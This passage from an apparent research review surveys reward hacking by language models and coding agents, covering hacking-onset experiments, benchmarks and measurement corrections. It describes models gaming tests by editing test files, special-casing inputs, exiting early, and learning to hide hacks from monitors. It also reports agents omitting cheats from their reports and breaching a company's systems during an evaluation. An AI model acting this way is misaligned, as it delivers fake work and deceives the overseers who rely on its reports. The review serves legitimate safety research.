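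The Llama-3.2-3B curves look like smooth growth from different starting points. The other two are harder to explain this way, because a higher starting share should make hacking rise sooner without changing its final rate. Their final rates may depend on how many problems the model can solve honestly, but the experiment did not test this.

The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after seeing about 190 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but about 80% of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000. The larger dataset also gave it far more practice at honest solutions, which could explain some of the difference. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time when it learned the hack unaided, yet what appears to be the same model reached only 19% after fine-tuning on data that contained 5% hacks. The honest examples in the other 95%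 may have kept the rate down.

Under Moya and colleagues' theory, if hacking takes over from a share near zero, leakage must be positive, at least early in training. Fine-tuning could make leakage positive by changing the directions s_C and s_H as well as the starting share. Alternatively, some problems may be too hard for the model to solve, so only a hack ever earns a reward on them, and the habit of hacking then spreads to other problems. Nobody has measured leakage in these runs, so the theory is compatible with them but has not predicted them.

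### Predicting the onset of hacking

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that a language model that hacks more before training does not always reach a given hack rate sooner, although it should if the spread of hacking depended only on growth from a starting share. They collected 325 training runs with 33 recipes, where a recipe includes the starting model, prompt order, learning rate and number of attempts per prompt. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of all attempts are hacks.

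Most runs used 992 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the model's solution, but the prompt didn't include the function. A model could therefore write its own run_tests() that accepted any solution. Deng and colleagues counted an attempt as a hack if it included a test function that was too lenient, even if the solution was right, so their hack rate isn't exactly pq.

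Some models that started with higher hack rates reached onset later than others that started with lower rates. Even with the same starting model, onset changed with the prompt order, the learning rate and the number of attempts. This is consistent with growth in log odds, because onset depends on the growth rate as well as the starting point, so the initial hack rate alone isn't enough to predict onset.

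The number of attempts matters partly because training can reinforce a rare hack only after the model produces it. If a hack occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a step with 16 prompts and 16 attempts at each has a 23% chance of including it. With 64 attempts at each prompt, the chance is 64%.

Prompt difficulty also matters under GRPO, which calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one of 16 attempts passes, it gets an advantage of 3.9, but if half of them pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1. A lone hack on a hard problem is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a hack on a problem that the model often solves honestly. This fits another result from Deng and colleagues, in which hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than it did under many other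 orders. They suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hack.

SimHack is a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking without running the training. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other response, starting from rates measured before training. At each step it draws simulated responses to the scheduled prompts, then adjusts the probabilities for every prompt, because reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. It estimates the size of these adjustments from a few reference runs.

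Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B with a single recipe, then predicted onset for Qwen3-4B under eight recipes with ten seeds each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset across recipes was 0.85. For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

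One recipe, with a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero under both methods. Its runs probably never reached onset, in which case the analysis would have assigned them all the final step. Without this recipe, the simulator still does better, with an average error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the real runs.

They also used the simulator to choose four new prompt orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the simulator guided the choice before the runs. But all the prompts came from the same pool as the reference runs, so the result does not show that the simulator could predict a new loophole.

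In a smaller set of runs, the model was asked for minimal code and shown some example tests, which it could pass by hard-coding the answers. Before training, ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were more common than hard-coded ones, but hard-coding came to dominate. Both kinds of response could earn the full reward, so this is evidence that training favours some accepted behaviours over others, contrary to the noise model's prediction of a constant share.

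### What changes before hacking becomes common

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs of hacking in the text a language model can produce about its task. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competitive programming problems with an incomplete test harness. A program could pass without solving the problem by returning an object that tested as equal to everything, by ending the process before the tests ran, or by adding a configuration file that changed how the tests behaved.

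At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers. The abilities passed a fixed threshold in this order:

| Training step | Development |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model judges whether a solution is correct |
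| 47 | It predicts what the proxy test will accept |
| 103 | It explains how a wrong solution could exploit the test |
| 164 | It hacks in at least 25% of attempts at two evaluations in a row |

The share of solutions that passed the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the incomplete tests rose to 86%.

Exploit reasoning appeared before hacking became frequent, which suggests but does not show that the model understood the exploit before using it. In Beigi and colleagues' example, the hack came first. At step 40, the model submits the object that equals everything and explains it as a legitimate way to ensure equality. By step 140, it submits the same hack while acknowledging that it does not solve the problem. The model may therefore have stumbled on the hack, received rewards for it and only later learned to describe it as an exploit.

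The answers still helped to predict later behaviour. Among checkpoints with hack rates below 5%, those with high scores on all three abilities averaged a hack rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. The comparison used 200 checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so they provide much less information than 200 separate runs would.

This kind of forecast does not contradict the proof that the training record cannot reveal hacks. In that proof, the record includes the language model's parameters, and therefore any answer the model would give when questioned. The questions work here because pre-training has already taught the model something about what makes a program correct, and because the judges share that knowledge.

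A further experiment suggests that the hack rate does not show how well a model understands the exploits. At step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%, the researchers switched training to the full tests. Hacking fell to 3%, but the model's answers still showed nearly the same understanding of the exploits. After 80 steps on the full tests, the researchers restored the faulty ones, and the hack rate rose back to 25% in 22 steps.

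The higher starting point accounts for some of this speed. As a rough comparison, the odds of hacking in the original run doubled in about 16 steps as the hack rate rose from 25% to 40%. But at that pace, climbing from 3% to 25% would take about 55 steps, not 22. In Moya and colleagues' terms, training had changed the directions s_C and s_H or the way responses varied, so the hacked share alone was not enough to predict what happened next.

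### More accurate verifiers and developers' own reports

A more accurate verifier accepts fewer wrong responses, which should lower the starting hacked share and weaken hack bias. The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues are consistent with this. Exploitation of the judge's errors grew during training when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but stayed fairly low with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

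That contrast resembles starting above or below a tipping point, but there are other explanations. The two judges may have made different kinds of error, and some kinds may be easier to learn to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted errors only among newly credited criteria, while q covers all accepted responses. Finally, a judge can reject good answers, which the theory assumes never happens. True correctness can then fall even when hacks do not spread, because training moves the model away from correct solutions that went unrewarded.

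Developers have also reported hacking in their own coding environments. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) and Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) both describe models that learned to manipulate tests instead of solving tasks. Anthropic also found that learning to hack could lead to misaligned behaviour on tasks unrelated to coding, a much wider spread than SimHack simulates, which is only between programming problems.

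A monitor can get around the limits that Moya and colleagues proved, because it has knowledge that the verifier lacks. But once its verdict counts towards the reward, it becomes another proxy that models can hack. When the OpenAI researchers added a monitor's judgment to the training reward, they found that models could learn to hide their hacking from it.

These reports make it more plausible that the small experiments resemble real training. They provide less evidence about the law of growth, because neither study was designed to compare formal models of it.

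### Smooth growth, a threshold or chance discovery

The shape of a hacking curve has at least three possible explanations. Hacking may grow smoothly from a small beginning, take over only after crossing a threshold, or wait until the model happens to discover the hack. A single run can look the same under all three, so repeated runs matter a good deal:

| Experiment | Repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|
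| Moya and colleagues, simulations | 10 feature draws | Outcome depended on the starting share and leakage |
| Moya and colleagues, language model | 5 seeds for each of 2 starting points | Hacks took over in every run |
| Deng and colleagues, target recipes | 10 seeds for each of 8 recipes | Onset varied within and between recipes |
| Khalifa and colleagues | One smoothed curve plotted for each hacking model | Some models hacked and others did not |
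| Beigi and colleagues | Averages over runs, number of seeds not given | Hacking followed changes in the model's answers |

Deng and colleagues' runs provide the best evidence about how chance affects onset. Across the seven recipes with nonzero errors, the median onset of five runs differed by 27% on average from that of five others that varied only in random seed. Chance therefore affects onset but does not fully determine it. If each step had the same small probability of triggering onset, regardless of earlier steps, the two medians would differ by roughly 90% on average. A period of random discovery followed by more regular growth would fit the observed variation better.

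Chance could also explain some of the apparent resistance to hacking in Countdown-Code. A model whose hack rate stays near zero may be unlikely to hack under any seed, or it may, by chance, not have produced the hack in that run. Only more runs with different seeds could distinguish these explanations. Llama-3.1-8B's low hack rate in Countdown-Code does not seem to be a general trait, since Beigi and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a hack rate of 48% in their environment.

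The simulations give the clearest support for a threshold in the hacked share, but they were built from the equations that predict it. The language-model runs give little support. Moya and colleagues started with a hacked share above 50% and saw only growth, while hacking in the other experiments grew from very low rates. If the models in those other experiments had a threshold, it must have been close to zero. If a threshold exists, runs with the same training recipe should show hacking shrink from one starting share and grow from a slightly higher one.

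Beigi and colleagues propose a threshold in model size instead. In their setup, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters finished with hack rates of 8%, 48% and 65%. Three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady increase, and other results don't fit a single threshold that applies across setups. Deng and colleagues observed hacking in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and in Countdown-Code a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the hack unaided while the 7-billion-parameter version did not. Whether a model is large enough to hack seems to depend on how hard the hack is to find and how hard the honest task is to solve.

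## Comparing the predictions with test tampering by coding agents

Most of the controlled training experiments on test tampering used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Commercial coding agents are much larger, and their developers rarely publish the rewards they train on. Researchers can still give a finished agent a task, leave it a way to cheat, and count how often it cheats. However, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, notes that a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation. If it hacks anyway, the behaviour presumably carried over from training. The formal models describe how a reward changes a model during training, so hack rates in finished agents test them only indirectly.

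### Four ways to count hacks

One way to identify a hack with certainty is to set a task that can't be completed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with self-contained programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, altering the tests to contradict the written instructions. The one-off version of a task changes a single expected value, for example by requiring a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. The conflicting version keeps the right answer and adds a second test that requires a different one. The agents were told to follow the specification and not to change the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

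GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. These rates measure cheating when honest success is impossible, so they don't estimate how often an agent cheats in ordinary work.

Hidden tests can help detect hacks on solvable tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. However, a solution can fail hidden tests because of an honest bug, and some bad solutions pass. Three submissions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed every test with shortcuts that did not solve the general problem.

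Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text games such as Wordle. Agents played with access to a mock file system that contained a hidden solution file or source code with a bug, and software recorded every time an agent opened the file or used the bug. This method counts the planted hacks exactly, but it misses hacks that the designers did not think of, and the tasks are games rather than programming.

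Reviewing transcripts can catch hacks that nobody planted. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems with open-ended scores, METR staff inspected runs with unusually high scores. On HCAST, a broader set of tasks whose scores cannot exceed 1, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. METR found that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs and at least 30% of RE-Bench runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may explain much of the difference, although the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different software around the model.

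Zhong and colleagues found agents that changed the tests, made their output compare as equal to anything, returned different outputs when given the same input twice, or treated particular test inputs as special cases. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of these methods in more than 14% of their hacks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of theirs, so making the test files read-only works much better against them than against GPT-5 and o3. In longer tasks, agents also look up answers in places they are not supposed to use, or make up the results of steps they skipped. Some hacks reach well beyond the task. In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

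### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge that reads transcripts misses some hacks and flags some honest runs. Its sensitivity is the fraction of hacks it catches, and its specificity is the fraction of honest runs it leaves alone. The rate it reports is

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true hack rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

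Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 5% of runs. The true rate of hacking is then 0.03/0.88, or about 3.4%. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge catches 31 of the 34 hacks and also flags 19 runs without hacks, so nearly two in five flags are false alarms.

When hacks are rare, the estimated hack rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the judge flags the same 5% of runs, a specificity of 0.99 implies a true rate of 4.5%, and 0.96 implies 1.2%. A judge with a specificity of 0.98 would flag 2% of runs even if no model ever hacked, so a difference between models at 0.5% and 1.5% would be no evidence that one hacks more than the other.

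Sensitivity matters more for comparisons between models, because it varies with the task and the kind of hack. Zhong and colleagues tested whether Claude models could detect cheating in runs known to contain it. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating runs on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where they sometimes accepted an agent's claim that it was preserving compatibility with older code. If two models both hack in 20% of runs, and a judge with a specificity of 0.98 catches 89% of one model's hacks and 42% of the other's, it would report hacking rates of 19% and 10%.

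A judge did much better in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which ran three Claude 5.5 models on the altered LiveCodeBench problems. The judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, while fixed rules that looked for suspicious actions caught 27 of the 55. However, every cheat was a plain special case in the code, and the judge came from the same family as the agents. Asking the agents also worked, as all 55 final reports admitted the special case when a prompt requested a report. But Sonnet and Opus never volunteered it in their 52 cheats.

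If nobody knows the judge's sensitivity, comparing two independent detection methods can give a rough estimate of how many hacks both missed. METR compared its two methods on a set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. The language-model monitor found four hacks and the check of high scores found three. Two of these were the same, so the methods found five hacks in total. If the methods miss hacks independently, the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. The real total is probably higher because obvious hacks are easier for both methods to find, but the estimate is very rough with numbers this small.

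### Do agents hack more on harder tasks?

Two lines of theory suggest that coding agents should tamper with tests more often on harder problems. Under GRPO, training reinforces a hack most strongly on problems that the model rarely solves. An agent with limited effort also saves more of it by cheating when an honest solution takes more work.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) has the cleanest test of this. Agents clean data, search logs, speed up programs or reconstruct records in several steps, and can take shortcuts. Each step has a standard version and a hard version with more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. All 13 models hacked more often on the hard version. The hack rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0.6% to 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The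 odds of hacking rose by a factor of 1.8 for o3 and 6.7 for DeepSeek-V3, so the models that seldom hacked had the largest relative increases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from zero to 1.8%, which is too few hacks to be convincing on its own.

Roth and colleagues varied difficulty more gradually, making three games harder in five stages, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most of the five models. Each combination of model, game and level had ten runs, so a single rate can have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, and the general pattern is more reliable than any one curve.

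The evidence from real software is looser. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The environment had no network access, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched the project's history, and others went on to search the whole file system. Seven of the eight models did this on a fix to the LLVM compiler, but none did when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice.

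Gui measures difficulty by the spread of rewards over repeated runs. For a pass-or-fail reward, the spread is greatest when a model succeeds about half the time and zero when it always fails. The results therefore show more searching at the edge of what models can do, but they don't show what happens on tasks far beyond it. Some of the commands counted as attempts are also ordinary engineering in certain tasks, as Gui acknowledges for a task about a broken build.

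Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with agents cheating more on the impossible versions of easier SWE-bench tasks. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. None of Zhong and colleagues' tasks has an honest solution, so making the original problem harder doesn't reduce the reward for honesty. But it makes the code harder to understand, and an agent often has to understand the code to cheat. Thaman's design made honest work harder without changing the shortcuts, whereas harder tasks in Zhong and colleagues' design made cheating harder too.

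The data are therefore consistent with the prediction if difficulty means the effort honest work takes relative to the hack, but they contradict the simpler claim that a harder problem always leads to more hacking.

It is less clear that an agent has to fail before it cheats. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. But Ghosh found that 16 of the 55 cheats came before the agent had run any tests, and that the number of failed test runs in a row predicted cheating no better than chance. In those tasks, the agent could read the tests and see the contradiction immediately. Failure may matter more when the agent can discover an obstacle only by working on the task, as in Gui's experiments.

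### Do larger tasks leave more room for hacking?

Wang and Huang's model predicts that evaluation covers a shrinking share of an agent's work as the agent gains tools. None of these benchmarks varies the number of tools on a fixed task, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) varies the size of the software. Its 30 tasks range from a data format parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test does both in one query.

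All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with code size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. But code size alone is a poor predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21).

The number of visible tests hardly changed with task size. Short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, and long ones averaged 54 for 45,600. That is one test for every 96 lines in the short tasks and one for every 844 in the long ones. We would expect thinner coverage to produce the larger gap, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of coverage and size. Separating them would require adding visible tests to the largest tasks until their coverage matched that of the short ones.

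It is also unclear how much of the gap is hacking. Zhao and colleagues define any positive gap as reward hacking because the written specification already requires the features to work together. One agent did produce a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised answers. But an agent that builds each feature sensibly and fails to connect them also has a gap, without exploiting anything. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that much of the gap reflects limited ability. Longer search did not remove the gap, and the worst cases often became worse.

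Thaman also measures size by the number of steps in a chain, where each step needs the output of the one before. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five, the first length that includes a step the agent cannot check. Thaman thinks this inability to check is the cause, which is sensible, but each of the 13 models ran only five chains of each length. The average rate of 8.1% at length five would correspond to about five hacked chains out of 65.

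The data on task size are consistent with the prediction that visible scores overstate quality more as test coverage decreases. We can't determine from them whether deliberate hacking grows at the same rate.

### Does reinforcement learning make hacking more common?

Earlier experiments on small models directly support this prediction, because they followed hacks as they emerged during reinforcement learning. The closest comparison at full scale is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pre-training and each have 671 billion total parameters. DeepSeek post-trained V3 mainly on supervised examples, but trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. On Thaman's benchmark, V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

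Thaman rightly calls the comparison observational. The two models differ in their whole post-training, not only in the role of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero lacked V3's supervised examples, which may have taught V3 to follow instructions as intended. A better comparison would fine-tune one model on those examples, make two copies, and apply reinforcement learning to only one.

The same benchmark shows a similar ordering at other companies. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and between 6.8% and 11.8% for four reasoning models. At Anthropic, it was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.9% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Thaman classes as leaning more towards reasoning. The Anthropic comparison depends heavily on that classification. Anthropic also trained the Claude 4.5 models with reinforcement learning, as part of a broader process, and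 they never hacked on the standard tasks, so reinforcement learning alone cannot be enough to make hacking common.

The measurements have problems too. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed hacks. Even with no misses in 50 runs, nearly 6% of unflagged runs could contain hacks. Since the rules flagged 6.5% of all runs, the true average could be between about 6% and nearly 12%. The false alarms are about 0.4% of all runs, and if they fall evenly across models, they could account for most of V3's 0.6%. V3's rates for individual task families, between 0.4% and 0.8%, are also hard to reconcile with the stated sample of ten instances of six steps each, in which a single hack would give a rate of 1.7%.

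None of this is likely to eliminate a 13-point gap. The data are consistent with the prediction that models trained mostly with reinforcement learning hack more, but they do not show how much of the difference reinforcement learning caused.

### Do more capable models hack more?

The best-known support for this idea comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They studied small reinforcement learning agents, not language models, and made the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times as large while keeping the reward fixed. True reward fell as the networks grew for five of their nine proxy rewards, and in four of those five the agent's behaviour changed abruptly.

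In one example, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it made the average commute longer, because the stopped car never arrived. A researcher extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this. For the other four proxies, including one in an Atari game where larger networks flew better, true reward did not fall as the networks got larger.

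Coding agents do not show a comparable rise. Gabor and colleagues tested ten models in the same software and found no clear trend in hacking over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking fell as capability increased. Zhong and colleagues report that stronger models generally cheated more, and that GPT-5 performed best and cheated often, but the newer Claude models they tested cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the three Claude 5.5 models, Ghosh measured cheating rates of 1.7% for Haiku, the smallest, 21.7% for Sonnet, and 2.8% for Opus, the largest.

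In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of tasks and never hacked on the standard versions, while o3 succeeded at 87.9% and hacked in 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and hacking was about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

These results conflict with the claim that hacking always rises with capability, but not with Pan and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments changed only the network, whereas successive Claude models also differ in their data, rewards and safety training. The data also cannot show whether there is a capability threshold of the kind Wang and Huang propose, above which models make their work harder to evaluate, because a model past that threshold might well have a low measured hack rate.

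Hack rates can also fall because newer models can solve more of a fixed set of tasks. Suppose a model hacks 20% of the problems it cannot solve and none of the others. An older version that cannot solve half the benchmark has a hack rate of 10%, and a newer one that cannot solve a tenth of it has a rate of 2%, although both are equally likely to hack a problem they cannot solve. Gabor and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. Impossible tasks avoid the problem because no model can solve them without cheating. The newer Claude models cheated less on these tasks too, so improved ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for Claude.

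Hacking also distorts the measurement of capability. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

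| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts hacked attempts as failures, but this underrates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives a model the same credit for finding the answer as for doing the work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, so the scoring rule alone could greatly change a plot of hacking against capability.

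### Do instructions and warnings reduce hacking?

In several experiments, adding a sentence to the prompt had a very large effect on hacking by coding agents. The formal models predict little about this effect, because the added sentence changes neither the agent's parameters nor the reward used to train them. The size of the effect suggests that hacking is not a fixed habit, since a fixed habit should depend little on the wording of the prompt.

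Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four forbade changing the tests. The loosest asked the agent to pass all the tests, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving the agent a way to stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%.

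Ghosh tested single sentences, having registered the hypotheses for three of them in advance. Sonnet 5.5 attempted the same 60 one-off tasks under each condition:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

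When a notice mentioning a human reviewer was added to the prompts for the same tasks, the model stopped cheating on 16 tasks and started cheating on none. If the notice had no effect, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and the chance of all 16 being toward not cheating would be 1 in 65,536. The model still passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks with a notice, compared with 29 without one.

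Warnings might only move cheating to places where the model expects nobody to look. To test this, Ghosh told Sonnet that the session was recorded but also gave it a private tool, falsely described as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it got only the recording notice and 24 when it got no notice. It did not use the private tool for any of the four cheats.

Wang and Huang suggested estimating how far evaluation drives an agent's behaviour by comparing the agent with and without evaluation. Ghosh's notices come close to that comparison. The sentence that mentioned no observer worked better than the sentences about reviewers, perhaps because it named the exact hack the model was using. This suggests that expected evaluation was not the main influence. A comparison based on the reviewer notices would therefore attribute to evaluation some of the effect that a plain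 reminder can have.

Other results are much less encouraging. METR tested four added instructions on a task that o3 often hacked, with 20 runs for each. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference, and it still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate in all five of their models, though not to zero. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning had little effect, though two of them hacked less.

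Instructions usually reduce hacking, but the reduction ranges from almost none to nearly complete, depending on the model and the task. These data cannot be used to distinguish between the formal models, because none of them predicts the size of the effect. The data do show that a language model's hack rate depends on the prompt, so a comparison between two language models should use the same prompt for both, and preferably several prompts.

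### Other differences that affect the comparison

Some benchmark tasks can lead even a well-behaved agent to hack. Gabor and colleagues found that nine of their 154 problems were ambiguous, with tests that either contradicted the problem or accepted only one of several valid answers. Three commercial agents hard-coded answers on 22% to 44% of the ambiguous problems and on at most 2.1% of the other 145. OpenAI's Codex did so on four of the ambiguous problems and one of the others. Its rate across all 154 problems would be 3.2%, mostly because of faulty questions. It is debatable whether such cases count as hacking, since the agent may have had no other way to pass.

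Developers' countermeasures also complicate the comparison. Claude models had a reputation for finding fixes in a project's later history, but Gui saw Claude Opus 4.8 make no such attempt on the 20 tasks, apart from a package query that looked like normal work. Gui concludes that newer Claude models no longer have the problem. Training against detected hacks could produce this result by removing the behaviour, but it could also leave only the hacks that detectors miss, as OpenAI found when it trained a model against a monitor. METR says GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

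Evaluators' countermeasures also affect hack rates. When Thaman restricted file access, checked each step and protected the scoring code, the average hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed about the same. A difference of that size between two benchmarks could come entirely from how well their designers closed loopholes.

The hardest problem is that outsiders do not know what rewards these agents were trained with. Gui argues that models learned to search for existing fixes in training environments that leaked them. This would explain why different models used similar sequences of commands in a place where there was no fix to find. But Gui had no access to the training environments, and a capable model might also have searched without having learned to in training.

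Applying the formal models requires this missing information. The account of hacking under pass-or-fail rewards starts from the share of accepted responses that were hacks, and the multitask model starts from the weight that evaluation gave to each quality. Neither number is available for commercial agents. An agent's low hack rate may come from accurate verifiers, from penalties for hacks that a monitor caught, or from training tasks with no loophole the agent could find. In the last case, training neither rewarded nor penalized hacking, so the agent's record on existing benchmarks would be a poor guide to what it would learn from a new loophole.

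## Designing an experiment that tells the models apart

Outsiders cannot see how often a commercial agent's training rewarded a hack, but researchers who train a model themselves can control it. Such an experiment is only useful if the formal models expect different results. The models fall into four families:

- Geometric models explain a fall in true reward by the angle between the proxy and the true reward.
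- Noise models treat the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and make predictions from the distribution of the error.
- Multitask models divide limited effort among several qualities, only some of which earn reward.
- Growth models describe how hacks gain on correct responses when a verifier accepts both.

### What each family predicts

In the table, "nothing" means that a family makes no prediction, which is different from predicting no change.

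| Observation | Geometric | Noise and tails | Multitask effort | Growth under a verifier | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the true-reward curve | Rises, then may fall after a turn | Rises with independent normal errors, can fall with other errors | Levels off, or falls as omitted qualities run down | Rises, falls, or does one and then the other | No, all four allow a rise and fall |
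| More preference data | Smaller fall, if the angle shrinks | Smaller fall, if the errors shrink | Nothing, unless the data cover an omitted quality | Nothing | Not geometric from noise |
| Trimming extreme rewards | Nothing in general | Prevents a collapse caused by heavy tails | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, tests heavy tails |
| Which qualities decline | Nothing | Nothing | Unrewarded ones that compete with rewarded ones | Nothing beyond correctness | Yes, tests multitask |
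| Higher starting hack rate | Nothing | Hacked share on each prompt stays where it started | Nothing | Earlier onset, perhaps a tipping point | Yes, noise from growth |
| More tools | Nothing | Nothing | Untested qualities suffer more | Nothing, unless tools make the hack easier to find | Yes, tests multitask |

Researchers most often report that true reward rises and then falls, but this result is the least useful for choosing between the families.

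Varying the amount of preference data also does little to separate the models, because the geometric and noise families both predict that more data reduces the fall. Khalaf and colleagues found hacking more apparent when the proxy had less training data, which fits both. Exact formulas for the effect of data are also hard to distinguish, as the near-tie between log M and its square root showed. The experiment below therefore varies the conditions behind the last four rows instead of the amount of preference data.

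### A crossed experiment on program speed

Suppose an agent has to make a slow function run faster without changing what the function does. Every run uses the same base model and the same few hundred tasks. The verifier accepts a program if it passes the visible tests and a timing script reports a large enough speed-up. The loophole is that the agent can edit the timing script. A hidden test suite and a protected clock measure the true result, and an accepted program is a hack if it fails the hidden tests or the protected clock doesn't show a large enough speed-up.

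| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Starting chance of the exploit | About 0.1% or 2% of attempts |
| Qualities tested, out of eight | Two or six |
| Tools available | 4 or 20 |
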